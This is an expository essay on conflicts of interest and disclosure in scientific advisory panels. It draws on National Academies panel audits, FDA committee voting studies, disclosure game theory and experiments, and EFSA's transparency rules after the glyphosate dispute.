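Goozner and Maudlin got a very different number when they searched public sources for the backgrounds of 320 people on 21 panels. They found that 56 of them, or 18 percent, had a financial tie within the past five years to a company or industry with a direct stake in the panel's work. The Academies had publicly disclosed fewer than half of the industry ties. Goozner and Maudlin also counted 66 members who leaned towards industry and only nine who worked for, or were closely aligned with, environmental, health or public interest groups. On a panel reviewing the Department of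 Energy's carbon capture and storage programme, ten of the 11 members had ties to industries that emit carbon.

Definitions probably account for much of the gap. At the time, the Academies counted only current interests, so a research contract that ended a week before a panel formed did not count. David Bellinger could therefore join a panel on the risks and benefits of seafood after working on a similar study partly funded by the fishing industry. The choice of panels also matters, because Goozner and Maudlin did not pick theirs at random. Most dealt with health or environmental regulation, where industry ties are likely to be common, so their 18 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for all Academies panels.

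The audit's evidence is stronger on disclosure than on balance, because anyone can check whether a biography mentions a consulting contract, while classing a scientist as pro-industry requires more judgement. Goozner and Maudlin counted long-term financial relationships as evidence of a point of view. They did not assess the quality of any report, so the audit cannot show that these ties changed a conclusion.

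### The crops committee

The best-documented dispute concerns the panel that wrote the Academies' 2016 report on genetically engineered crops. The report stated that the committee "did not identify any conflicts of interest among its members". In *Conflicts of interest among committee members* (2017), Sheldon Krimsky, an academic at Tufts University, and Tim Schwab, who worked for the campaign group Food & Water Watch, checked this statement against patents, journal disclosures, CVs and news stories. They looked for six kinds of tie to the industry from 2012 to 2016, including shares, consulting, company research money and patents on engineered crops.

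Krimsky and Schwab found financial ties for six of the 20 members. Five had received research funding from companies and five had patents or patent applications, with four people in both groups. All the ties were to interests that stood to gain from genetic engineering. Krimsky and Schwab looked back three years before the study, whereas the Academies considered only current interests. They concluded, however, that five of the six would appear to have met the Academies' definition too.

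The National Academies (2017) called it "unfair and disingenuous" to judge the panel by outsiders' idea of a conflict, and said that every member had complied with the Academies' policy. That is a fair objection to the longer window, but it does not explain why the other five members' patents and current grants fell outside the Academies' own definition. There may have been good reasons. For example, a university foundation owned one member's patents, and such patents may earn the inventor little. But the Academies do not publish their conflict reviews, so outsiders cannot check. They also told Krimsky and Schwab that comments alleging conflicts were not open to the public.

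In April 2017, the committee's members defended their report in a letter to *Nature Biotechnology*, *Elevating the conversation about GE crops* (Gould, Amasino, Brossard and colleagues, 2017). Under the journal's disclosure rule, which differed from the one applied to the committee, the letter carries a notice that its authors declare competing financial interests. The report had not given readers this information. Declaring a competing interest to a journal does not mean that someone is unfit to serve on a panel.

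None of this shows that the report was wrong. The letter was a reply to two critics who thought the panel had not been favourable enough to engineered crops. The panel had found that US yields of maize, soybean and cotton rose no faster after farmers adopted engineered varieties in 1996 than before, a finding unlikely to please a seed company. It had also answered 918 comments from 26 reviewers. There is fairly good evidence of non-disclosure, but little evidence that money influenced the conclusions.

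### Do ties change votes?

Academies panels work by consensus in private, so nobody can compare how members with and without financial ties voted. FDA drug committees, however, record their votes. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used these records to study 1,379 members who cast 15,739 votes at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It compared members with no ties to those with ties only to the company whose drug was under review, and to those with ties to both that company and its competitors.

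Members with a tie only to the applicant were more likely to vote in its favor than members with no ties (odds ratio 1.49). If a member with no ties had a 50 percent chance of voting for the applicant, a member with such a tie would have about a 60 percent chance. For members who sat on an advisory board for the applicant alone, the odds ratio was 4.97, which would make the chance about 83 percent. The difference was not statistically significant for members with ties to several firms (odds ratio 1.16).

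Earlier studies had found less evidence of a link between conflicts and votes. Pink Sheet, a drug industry trade publication, reported that researchers at the campaign group Public Citizen analysed 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found only a weak relationship. Excluding the members with conflicts would not have changed any outcome. Pham-Kanter had far more data and separated kinds of tie that earlier work had combined, but the result is still a correlation. A company may invite doctors onto its advisory board because they already like its drug, and a panel has reason to worry about such members even if the seat did not cause their bias.

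Experts who take money from many companies can still be biased. In a drug application, a competitor may lose if the applicant wins, so ties to both can bias an expert in opposite directions. But the companies affected by a report on engineered crops mostly want the same thing, so grants from three seed companies would all give a scientist reason to favour the technology. Pham-Kanter's finding therefore applies best to decisions about one firm's product, whereas many Academies studies cover a whole industry.

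### What the Academies changed

In April 2017, a month after dismissing Krimsky and Schwab's paper, the Academies said they would start naming members with recognised conflicts in reports and in the drafts sent to reviewers. Until then the names had appeared only on the website. They also extended the conflict rules to their staff. Marcia McNutt, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, announced a wider revision on May 1, according to Taylor's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*. The crops committee said in a letter, which the Genetic Literacy Project reprinted in part, that claims about its members had not prompted any of these changes.

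The Academies' September 2021 policy required disclosure of relationships over a five-year period, longer than the three years Krimsky and Schwab had asked for. They had also wanted the Academies to abolish the $10,000 threshold for investments, but the Academies raised it to $15,000.

Three months later the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, sent McNutt 11 further demands. POGO based its case on an Academies report from February 2021, before the new policy, about medicines sold in vials that hold more than one patient needs. The panel that wrote it advised Congress not to make drug companies repay the cost of the wasted drug. The report did not mention that at least seven of the panel's 14 members had current or past ties to drug companies. One of them worked as an expert witness for Merck at $875 an hour while serving on the panel. The Academies had declared unavoidable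 conflicts for two other members.

POGO demanded, among other things, that the Academies publish nominees' ties before the comment period began, disclose their own funding from interested companies, and require outside speakers to declare their interests. The Academies' funding had also become an issue with the crops report, because Monsanto, DuPont and Dow had each reported giving them between $1 million and $5 million. The Academies have since met at least part of the demand about nominees, as they promise in the 2025 form to disclose relationships when they announce a panel's members.

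POGO's other demands would exclude more people. It wanted to abolish the $15,000 threshold, end the exemption for research grants awarded on merit, and disqualify anyone with a relevant tie in the previous ten years, with publicly explained exceptions. These changes could rule out a large share of the people who have worked on subjects such as drug pricing or crop genetics.

### Do strict rules remove the people who know most?

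The main objection to excluding people with conflicts is that panels lose expertise, and there is some evidence for it. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) studied FDA drug committees before and after an act of Congress that in effect excluded members with conflicts. The average expertise of members fell sharply, and votes for approval went up, the opposite of what one would expect if industry ties had been driving approvals. Using the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, Cooper and Golec found a weak link between ties and votes to approve. With a broader definition, members with ties were less likely to vote for approval.

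A change in the law is a useful test because committee members did not choose it. But more votes for approval do not necessarily mean worse decisions, and the mix of drugs under review may have changed over the same years. The loss of expertise is more worrying, because a less expert committee might find it harder to spot a weakness in a company's trial.

The crops committee supports the same conclusion. According to Krimsky and Schwab, the six members with ties supplied all of the panel's expertise in plant biotechnology, molecular biology, plant breeding, weed science and food science. This does not prove that scientists without ties were unavailable, and the Academies did not argue that they were. If the Academies had believed that, their rules allowed them to appoint the six, declare the conflicts unavoidable and disclose them to readers.

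The objection is therefore a reason to be careful about excluding people, but it is a weak argument against disclosure, because publishing a tie removes nobody from a panel except perhaps a few people who would rather keep it private. Experts can also inform a panel without writing its conclusions. The crops committee, for example, heard from 80 speakers, including leaders of companies that make the crops. A sensible rule might exclude people with a current tie to a single firm that has a direct stake, since the voting evidence is strongest for those ties, and invite them to testify instead. For older or weaker ties, publication is probably enough.

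### Bias without money

Disclosure forms work less well for personal beliefs than for financial interests. The chapter *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, in an Academies report on FDA committees, separated financial conflicts from "intellectual bias" but focused far more on the financial ones. In 2004 an Academies panel chaired by John Porter, a former congressman, recommended that federal agencies not ask candidates for their personal positions on issues. The Academies' own form had started asking about such positions in 2003.

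Professional habits are even harder to record on a form. The Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group, complained that ten of the 13 provisional members of a panel on the future need for primates in research had themselves used animals in research. Only three had expertise in the alternatives, and two of those also worked with animals. People who have built careers on a method may well overrate the need for it, even though this is not a financial conflict. From a different political position, the House Science Committee (2026) objected that members of a climate panel had links to nonprofits that support lawsuits over climate damage.

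Adding members of the public to expert panels does not fully solve this problem, because they can have industry ties too. FDA committees include patient and consumer representatives for balance. Kanter and Mankowitz examined 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022 and found that at 38 percent, at least one such representative was active in an advocacy group funded by drug companies. At about 11 percent of the meetings, the company whose drug was under review funded the group. The study did not test whether these representatives voted differently.

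The broadest criticism of academies of science and engineering is that their members' outlook biases them towards new technology. Geoffrey Hammond, a professor of mechanical engineering at the University of Bath, argued in Times Higher Education that fellows of the British academies share a scientific world view that leads them to favour technologies they see as advanced and to play down environmental, health and social drawbacks. Before the crops study began, 23 people, mostly academics, made a similar complaint to the US Academies. They wrote that the panel drew on institutions that look for technological ways to intensify farming and prioritise yield over the other causes of food insecurity.

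The charge is plausible, because people tend to enter fields they think worthwhile, and academies elect those who have succeeded in them. The Academies' policy also encourages panels to include Academy members. But Hammond argued the point without counting reports, and the crops study is a partial counterexample. After public comments and two resignations, the Academies added two sociologists and a molecular biologist to the panel. The panel's report questioned whether engineering had sped up yield growth and urged regulators to seek public input on new technologies.

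Hammond wanted the academies to acknowledge a technological bias. He also wanted the government to appoint an independent group to look for that bias in the academies' membership, terms of reference and findings. Such a group could compare an academy's reports over many years, which a review of a single panel cannot do. Someone would still have to choose the group's members and decide which of those members' views to count as bias.

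## When can information from an interested party be trusted?

A panel that excludes people with strong ties still needs their knowledge, because the company that makes a product usually knows more about it than anyone else. The panel then has to decide how far to trust what the company tells it.

Economists have studied that decision since the early 1980s. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of their theory into models in which the informed party can say anything and models in which it can withhold information but cannot lie. Nobody outside a seed company can check its assurance that its maize is harmless, but a panel can check a field trial that comes with its raw data.

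### Claims that nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender who advises a receiver, whose decision affects both. Economists call this "cheap talk" because a false message carries no more direct penalty for the sender than a true one. In the maize case, the seed company is the sender and the panel is the receiver. The company wants the panel to judge its maize somewhat safer than it is, but only up to a point, perhaps because an absurdly high rating would invite lawsuits later. The panel knows about this bias.

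A panel cannot rely on precise claims from a company that wants its product rated slightly too high. Suppose safety is rated from 0 to 1 and the company wants every rating to be 0.05 too high. If the panel believed exact figures, a company whose maize deserved 0.50 would report 0.55. If the panel noticed and subtracted 0.05, the company would report 0.60, and soon the panel could learn nothing from the figures. Vaguer claims can be more reliable. If the company can only call its maize poor, fair or good, it cannot exaggerate a fair rating by just 0.05. It has to choose between "fair" and "good", and "good" may raise the panel's estimate more than the company wants.

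The arithmetic is manageable if every level of safety is equally likely and losses are quadratic, meaning that an error twice as large does four times the harm. The panel wants its estimate a to match the true safety s, so it minimises (a − s)². The company wants the estimate to exceed the true safety by its slant b, so it minimises (a − s − b)². If the company's message tells the panel only that safety lies in a certain interval, the panel does best to choose the midpoint. A company whose product sits exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between their midpoints, or the boundary would move. Wolitzky (2024), in the MIT lecture *Cheap Talk*, uses this condition to show that each interval is 4b longer than the one below it.

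If the lowest interval has length d, the N intervals have a total length of Nd + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since d must be positive, the company can send N distinguishable messages only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. Dean (2017) reaches the same limit in different notation in lecture notes also titled *Cheap Talk*.

With b = 0.05, at most three messages fit, because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6 is below 1, while 2 × 4 × 3 × 0.05 = 1.2 is above 1. The lowest interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.13, so the cut points are at about 0.13 and 0.47.

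| Message | True safety | Panel's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Fair | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Good | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

A company at the upper cut point would like a rating of 0.52, midway between 0.30 and 0.73, so it has no reason to prefer either message. The three words reduce the panel's typical error from about 0.29 to about 0.13. But they convey bad news much more precisely than good news, because "poor" places the maize within a narrow band, while "good" covers more than half the scale. A panel should therefore give more weight to a company's admission of a problem than to its reassurance.

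If b = 0.25, the company cannot credibly send even two different messages, because 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.25 equals 1 and the lower interval would have no length. A company with this bias would like maize worth 0.50 to be rated 0.75, which does not seem like extreme self-interest. Yet none of its claims about safety are credible, so asking it gives the panel no information.

The company loses too, because it cannot persuade anyone that its maize is safe even when it is. Wolitzky points out that with quadratic losses both sides prefer the outcome in which more information gets through. A company therefore has a reason to accept outside checks before it knows its results, but may lose that reason once it has seen the results.

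The formula gives the most that talk can achieve. Every such game also has an outcome in which the sender's message is meaningless and the receiver ignores it.

Unlike the receiver in the model, real panels rarely know how biased a source is. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a version of the model, by Morgan and Stocken, that includes this uncertainty. In that version, a sender who shares the receiver's aims can report sufficiently low values exactly. This suggests that even a wholly sincere company scientist may be able to convince a panel of bad news but not of good news.

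Outside the model, a scientist who misleads a panel may also lose their reputation, and a company may face penalties. Blume and colleagues cite work in which such consequences let the receiver work out the truth completely, but only if the quantity being reported has no upper limit.

The model also covers only one question. Wolitzky gives an example, from work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller gains equally from either sale, so it has no reason to lie about which is better. Once it names the better one, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer is also better off. A panel could use this by asking a seed company which of its two varieties spreads less pollen, instead of asking whether its pollen is a problem. The answer is credible only if the company has no preference about which variety the regulator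 approves. Wolitzky doubts that the result is robust, since even a slight preference for one good could drive what the seller says.

### Results that a panel can check

The panel is much better off if the company can hide a test result but cannot fake it. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) is one of the original sources for the reason, which economists call unravelling. Suppose again that safety is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that everyone knows the company has tested its maize. If only companies with results above 0.8 publish, the silent ones average 0.4, so any silent company with a result between 0.4 and 0.8 would do better to publish. The remaining silent companies then average 0.2, so those above 0.2 want to publish too. This continues until only the worst possible result stays hidden, and the panel can infer that result from silence.

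In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) argue that a decision-maker may get all the relevant information from a single interested party, even if no other party competes to inform them. The decision-maker must be strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. A good panel knows the relevant variables fairly well, because its specialists know which tests a company ought to have run, but they often know much less about what the company wants.

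People are worse at interpreting silence than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested this with 324 people, most of them undergraduates, over 45 rounds. In each round, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more the more accurate the guess was, while the sender earned more the higher it was.

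In an experiment with students, senders could report a number to receivers or stay silent. They reported 4s and 5s more than 90 percent of the time, but 2s only 44.5 percent of the time and 1s only 11 percent. In theory, receivers should have guessed 1 whenever a sender stayed silent. Without feedback, they guessed about 2.3 on average, which was too high even given how senders actually behaved, so withholding a 2 was often profitable. When receivers learned the true number after each round, their average guess after silence fell to 1.9. Advisory panels seldom get such feedback because they may never learn what a company withheld. Experts may be more suspicious than students, but the experiment provides no evidence on that.

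Unravelling also fails when outsiders do not know whether the company has a result at all. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. Dye's explanation is that a manager may have no information and be unable to prove it, so managers with bad news can stay silent and pass for managers with no news. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, says this model fits clinical trials well because outsiders do not know when the results arrive.

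Suppose the seed company has a test result half the time. It will publish a result only if it beats T, the safety level the panel assumes when it hears nothing. When the panel hears nothing, either there was no test, in which case expected safety is 0.50, or the company is hiding a result below T, in which case expected safety is T/2. Setting T equal to the average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T is about 0.41 and the company hides every result below that.

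About 29 percent of companies that report no result are then hiding a bad one, but the panel cannot tell which. This harms the public, because maize that scored 0.05 receives a rating of 0.41. It also harms companies that never ran a test, because their maize receives the same 0.41 when the available evidence justified 0.50.

The threshold falls as the panel becomes more certain that the company has a result. If p is the probability that it has none, the threshold in this example is √p/(1 + √p).

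| Chance that the company has a result | Results it hides |
|---|---|
| 50% | Below 0.41 |
| 90% | Below 0.24 |
| 99% | Below 0.09 |
| Certain | None, except possibly the very worst |

Even when the panel is 90 percent sure that the company has a result, the remaining doubt lets the company hide nearly a quarter of the possible results.

A company may also stay silent to protect trade secrets. Smith also models a company that suffers a fixed loss when it publishes, for example because rivals gain useful information. If that loss is 0.10 on the same 0 to 1 scale, the company hides every result below 0.20, even if everyone knows that it ran the test. A panel could reduce the loss by offering to read results in confidence, but the public could then not check that part of the evidence.

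### Does it help to hear from both sides?

Milgrom and Roberts found that when a decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition between interested parties, such as a company and its opponents, is not generally enough to bring out the truth. Competition helps more if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one side then wants to publish the facts that the other would like to bury.

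Opponents can expose what an interested party leaves out only if they have the relevant facts. A campaign group can criticise a company's published pollen trial, but it cannot reveal an unpublished one it has never heard of. Hearing from several companies that sell the same technology may not help either, since they could all want the same result hidden.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) makes a different case for opposed parties, based on the incentive to find evidence. Suppose a regulator hires one neutral investigator to look for evidence for and against the maize, and can tie the fee only to the final decision. If the investigator finds strong evidence on both sides, the two may cancel out and the regulator leaves things as they are. The regulator would do the same if the investigator had found nothing, so the fee cannot reward the extra effort. Hiring two advocates and rewarding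 each when their own side wins avoids this problem, because each gains by searching further. *Partisan Advocates*, which presents a later model, also finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents, even when payment can depend on the information they provide as well as on the decision.

This argument supports letting interested parties submit evidence, but it gives little support for making them panel members. The advocates find the evidence, but somebody without their incentives still has to weigh it. The argument also depends on both sides being able to investigate. The formaldehyde manufacturers could afford to commission studies, whereas a small campaign group may have no laboratory and no access to the product. If only one side can pay for research, giving each side an hour to speak does not balance the evidence. The panel could correct some of this by asking its own staff, or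 a scientist with no stake, to look for what the weaker side would have looked for.

Wolitzky describes a theoretical way to get the truth from two interested parties. The decision-maker compares their reports and, if they differ, makes a decision that both parties dislike. Neither can then gain by lying while the other tells the truth. Real advisory panels can't do this, because they have no power to decide and could hardly recommend a bad policy as a punishment.

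### Does it help to declare the interest?

In the cheap-talk model, the receiver knows the sender's bias and corrects for it accurately. Disclosure rules depend on people doing much the same. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested what happens when real people have to correct for a disclosed bias, and found that disclosure could make advice worse.

Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, reports the experiment in full. The 147 participants, all Carnegie Mellon undergraduates, acted as advisers or estimators for six jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that all the values lay between $10 and $30. They then wrote a suggested value for an estimator, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the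 estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. About half of the reports from this second group carried a prominent note about how the adviser earned money.

| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate | Estimator's average error | Estimator's average pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, disclosed | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
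| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

Advisers also recorded their private estimates of each jar's value. Their advice exceeded those estimates by an average of $3.32 when their conflict of interest was undisclosed and $7.10 when it was disclosed. Estimators who read the disclosure discounted the advice more, but by less than $2.50, while the advice had risen by $4. Their errors were significantly larger than those of estimators who saw no disclosure. They also earned less, though this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

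Cain suggests two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. They may have expected estimators to discount the advice and raised their figures to compensate. They may also have felt less guilty because the estimators had been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports follow-up studies of both mechanisms.

The coin experiment was flawed because participants tended to undervalue the jars, so an inflated suggestion was sometimes closer to the truth than an honest one. Cain's second experiment used house prices, which people were better at estimating, and paired each of its 261 participants with the same partner for four rounds. Advisers again exaggerated more after disclosure. Their average suggestion was about $236,000 when their conflict of interest was hidden and about $255,000 when they had to declare it in their own handwriting. Advisers whose incentives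 matched the estimators' suggested about $204,000.

Other experiments disagree about how much harm disclosure does. Cain and Banker (2020) report in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that some suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. They argue in response that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy describe another coin-jar experiment, in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

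An expert panel has months, several members and its own knowledge, so it should discount biased advice better than the students who estimated a jar's contents after looking at it for ten seconds. But a panel's expertise does not stop advisers from exaggerating, as the advisers in that experiment did. A company scientist who declares an employer at the start of a presentation may feel freer to oversell the product afterwards.

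Publishing members' ties is still useful because it lets outsiders check a panel's membership, as critics did with the crops committee. The experiments did not test this use. They do show that a panel should not rely on a declaration of interest to correct for bias, so someone still has to check the company's claim if it matters.

### Asking for the list of tests

The most useful practical rule that follows from Dye's model is that a panel should ask each interested party for a list of every relevant test it has started, not just for results. Once the panel knows that a test took place, the company can no longer hide a bad result by leaving open whether it ran the test. If the company lists a pollen trial but declines to share the result, the panel can infer that the result was bad, even without the power to demand it.

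A list of all the trials a company has run also guards against selective submission. Suppose a company runs 12 trials whose results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and submits the best three. Those three will score about 0.85 on average, compared with 0.50 for all 12. Every submitted trial can be genuine and well conducted, so a panel can't detect the selection by checking only the quality of each study. It also needs to know about the other nine trials. Similarly, a panel assessing an AI company's safety tests needs to know about the unpublished ones.

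A useful list would give the date each test began, what it measured, who ran it and whether it finished. It would also include abandoned tests, because a company might stop a trial once the early figures look bad. These details are inferences from the model, not an established standard.

A company can still leave a test off the list, and if nobody can check the list, it is also cheap talk. Registering tests with an outside body before they begin would be safer, because the company does not yet know which results it will want to hide. If the tests were not registered, a panel could compare the list with what contract laboratories, former employees or regulators in other countries know, and ask a named officer of the company to sign it.

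The rule may also discourage testing, since a company that expects to list every trial could decide to run fewer. Jin and colleagues cite a 1985 argument by Matthews and Postlewaite that sellers may choose not to collect data on quality so that nobody can later demand it. Before seeing the company's list, a panel should therefore also write down which tests a careful company would have run, then ask about any that are missing.

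## What do panels do with material from companies, agencies and campaigners?

A panel that obtains a full list of tests still has to decide who else may read the results. Suppose the seed company sends the maize panel a letter, a pollen trial and a page on how it makes its seed. Publishing everything would reveal trade secrets to rivals, and the company may send less next time. But if the panel publishes nothing, the company's opponents cannot check the trial and have good reason to distrust whatever the panel concludes.

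### One letter in an Academies study

In Section 15, the U.S. Congress requires the Academies to make available the written material that outsiders present to a panel. The Academies keep it in a public access file, which anyone may inspect. In practice, according to the Academies, people ask for a list of the documents through a project's web page or a records office and then order the ones they want. Journalists and government employees get copies free, while others may have to pay. An environmental group could therefore read the seed company's letter and send a reply while the study is still running.

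The file makes private persuasion harder, but it covers only written material from outside. If a staff member condenses the company's 80-page trial report into two pages, the summary stays private, even if it is all that most panel members read. The file also need not record a phone call between the company and a staff member. Section 15 applies only to studies done under an agreement with a federal agency, so the law requires no file for studies that a foundation or the Academies themselves fund.

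The Academies could keep the page on seed production from the public, because they may withhold a document or close a meeting to protect information that the Freedom of Information Act exempts from release, such as classified material, trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Academies decide whether an exemption applies, and Section 15 gives the company's critics no way to appeal.

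The panel normally has to question the company's scientists in public. According to the National Academy of Engineering, the Academies announce these information-gathering meetings on their website in advance, so critics can hear the company's case and point out errors. But the rule does not affect whom the panel invites, and a panel could hear four company scientists and one ecologist at a fully open meeting. Anyone can send comments at any point in a project, which corrects some of the imbalance, although panel members can't cross-examine a written comment. Outsiders also need to know about a meeting to attend it, and in 1998 GAO found that the Academies had posted some project information late or incompletely, a problem they addressed during the audit.

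The panel then discusses the trial in private so that outsiders cannot influence its draft. Academy officials told GAO that opening these meetings could stifle debate. In a closed meeting, a member can admit to not understanding the company's statistics, or change position, without a lobbyist recording it. Afterwards the Academies publish a brief summary of who attended, the topics discussed and the materials the panel had. The summary need not record the arguments, so an outsider cannot tell whether the panel considered the pollen trial and rejected it or never read it.

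The outside reviewers may notice that a panel has overlooked or misread a document, but the panel does not have to agree with them. A reviewer can also bring in an interested party's view when that party's opponents can no longer reply. Section 15 requires the Academies to publish the main reviewers' names after the report comes out, but does not require them to publish the reviewers' comments or financial ties. Critics can then look for ties themselves, but by then it is too late to change the report.

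The Academies publish the report without edits from the sponsor, but if it contains material exempt from public disclosure, they must publish an abbreviated version instead. A panel can therefore base a conclusion on evidence that the public never sees, and the main protection against abuse is the panel's own restraint.

### The glyphosate studies

A regulator can demand more openness from companies than an academy can, because companies need the regulator's approval to sell their products. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks from food and pesticides for the European Union, and the European Commission usually makes the final decision. *Fragmented Transparency*, by de Boer, Morvillo and Röttger-Wirtz, reports that companies applying for approval produce the vast majority of the studies that EFSA and its counterpart for medicines rely on. The paper describes an "ownership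 paradigm" in which the agencies let companies largely control what the public could see of those studies, although no law had clearly struck that balance between company control and public access.

A dispute over glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller, put this arrangement under pressure. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer research agency classed glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. In November EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard. EFSA explained that it had assessed studies that the cancer agency had not. Some were unpublished, so other scientists could not check whether they justified EFSA's different conclusion.

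The EU General Court's *Hautala and Others v EFSA* (2019) shows how slowly disclosure on request can work. In March 2016, four members of the European Parliament asked EFSA for about 1,500 studies. They later narrowed the request to the cancer evidence, which left 182 studies, 100 of them already public. EFSA then consulted the companies that owned the rest, and at one stage it offered a secure reading room. Heidi Hautala, one of the four, objected that members had to enter such rooms without phones, laptops and sometimes even pens, according to *EU food safety authority proposes secure reading room*, a statement from their political group, Greens/EFA.

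In December 2016 EFSA released the raw data and tabulated findings of the 75 studies still in dispute. It withheld the sections on materials, experimental conditions, methods, results and discussion because releasing them might harm the companies commercially. EFSA maintained in *Glyphosate* that an outside scientist could scrutinise the evaluation using the data and EFSA's own background documents.

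That seems doubtful. A table may show that five mice in the highest-dose group developed tumours, but a reader also needs to know how the laboratory kept the mice, gave them the chemical and looked for tumours. EFSA's concern about the companies' investment was reasonable, though. De Boer and colleagues note that competitors make many of the requests for such documents, and a rival could gain from a study it did not pay for.

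The four members sued over the 12 studies they considered most important, and on March 7, 2019 the court annulled EFSA's refusal to release them. FeedNavigator's *EU court overturns EFSA decision to withhold unpublished studies* (2019) quotes the court's reasoning that the studies contained information relating to "emissions into the environment", for which EU law presumes an overriding public interest in disclosure. The public was entitled to know what these emissions were and to understand how they could affect the environment, according to a summary in the European Ombudsman's *Judgments of the General Court* (2019). This reasoning fits a weedkiller that farmers spray on fields, but would probably help less with studies of a sweetener or a food supplement. The ruling also came too late to inform the Commission's decision to renew glyphosate's approval, made 15 months earlier.

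### Europe's new rules

By then, a citizens' initiative to ban glyphosate had also complained about secret industry studies. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019), which has applied since 2021, changed the system for most products that EFSA assesses.

| | During the glyphosate dispute | Since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies EFSA knows about | Mainly those the company submits | Also those the company or its laboratory has to register |
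| What starts disclosure | Somebody asks for a document | EFSA accepts an application as valid |
| What stays secret | Whatever EFSA thinks would do too much commercial harm | A short list of items, if the company shows that release could cause significant harm |
| When outsiders can read studies | Often after the decision | During the assessment |

The register is close to the list of tests that disclosure theory recommends. When a company commissions a study to support an application, it must promptly give EFSA the study's title and scope, the laboratory's name, and the start and planned completion dates. Laboratories in the EU must report the same study separately, so a company can hide a study done there only if the laboratory also breaks the rules.

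If a company relies on an unregistered study, or leaves out a registered one, without a valid reason, EFSA rejects the application as inadmissible. The company can reapply after supplying what was missing, but EFSA waits six months before it starts checking the new application. For a profitable pesticide, the sales lost during that delay might cost more than the study did. *Transparency for public trust?* (2019), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, called the register an important victory because it was meant to stop companies from sending only favourable results.

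Companies may still ask EFSA to keep four types of information secret: how they make the product, their commercial links, their sourcing and business strategy, and the product's exact composition. Details of the manufacturing process or composition lose this protection if they matter to the safety assessment. EFSA has ten weeks to decide, and the company can ask it to reconsider and then go to court. So the seed company could probably withhold its page on production methods but not the methods section of its pollen trial.

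As soon as EFSA publishes a company's studies, it must also ask the public whether other relevant studies exist. When a company wants to renew an approval, the public can comment on the design of its planned studies before it carries them out. A critic can then object that a trial is too short before anyone knows the result. In exceptional disputes, the Commission can have EFSA order publicly funded studies to check the evidence.

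EFSA staff can advise companies before they apply, which might let an applicant influence the assessment. The regulation therefore bars the staff who give this advice from working on the same application, and EFSA publishes a summary of the advice. Section 15 has no similar rule for the staff of the US Academies.

The register has gaps. It covers only studies done to support an application, so a company might leave out an early test by describing it as ordinary research. Laboratories outside the EU have to report studies only if their country has an agreement with the EU. EFSA publishes the register's entries only after it receives an application and decides what to disclose. A company that gets a bad result and drops the product can therefore keep the study from the public, including people who buy a similar product from another seller.

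In FoodNavigator's *EFSA puts F&B at ‘competitive disadvantage’* (2025), food industry groups argue that long approval times lead firms to launch products outside the EU first and influence where they keep their research facilities, and they want the transparency rules changed. These groups would gain from lighter rules, and publication is not the only cause of the delays, so their complaint is weak evidence that openness drives firms away. The Commission has so far left the core of the system unchanged. The title of the proposal in the European Commission's *Simplification Omnibus Package* (2025) lists ten food and feed laws to amend, but not the general food law, which contains the register and the main publication rules.

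### The 1996 encryption study

Some evidence is too sensitive for any public register. In the early 1990s the US government relied on secret intelligence for much of its policy on encryption, the use of codes to keep information private. It treated strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export to make it harder for foreign governments and criminals to hide their messages from US intelligence agencies. It also promoted escrowed encryption, in which a third party keeps a copy of the key so that police with legal authority can read a message. The best-known version used a device called the Clipper chip.

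Software companies wanted to sell strong encryption abroad. Many did not want to make two versions of a product, so they sold the weaker export version at home too, which left American customers less secure. Civil liberties groups feared government intrusion. Defenders of the policy often replied, "if you knew what we knew, you would agree with us", a claim that nobody without access to the secret information could test.

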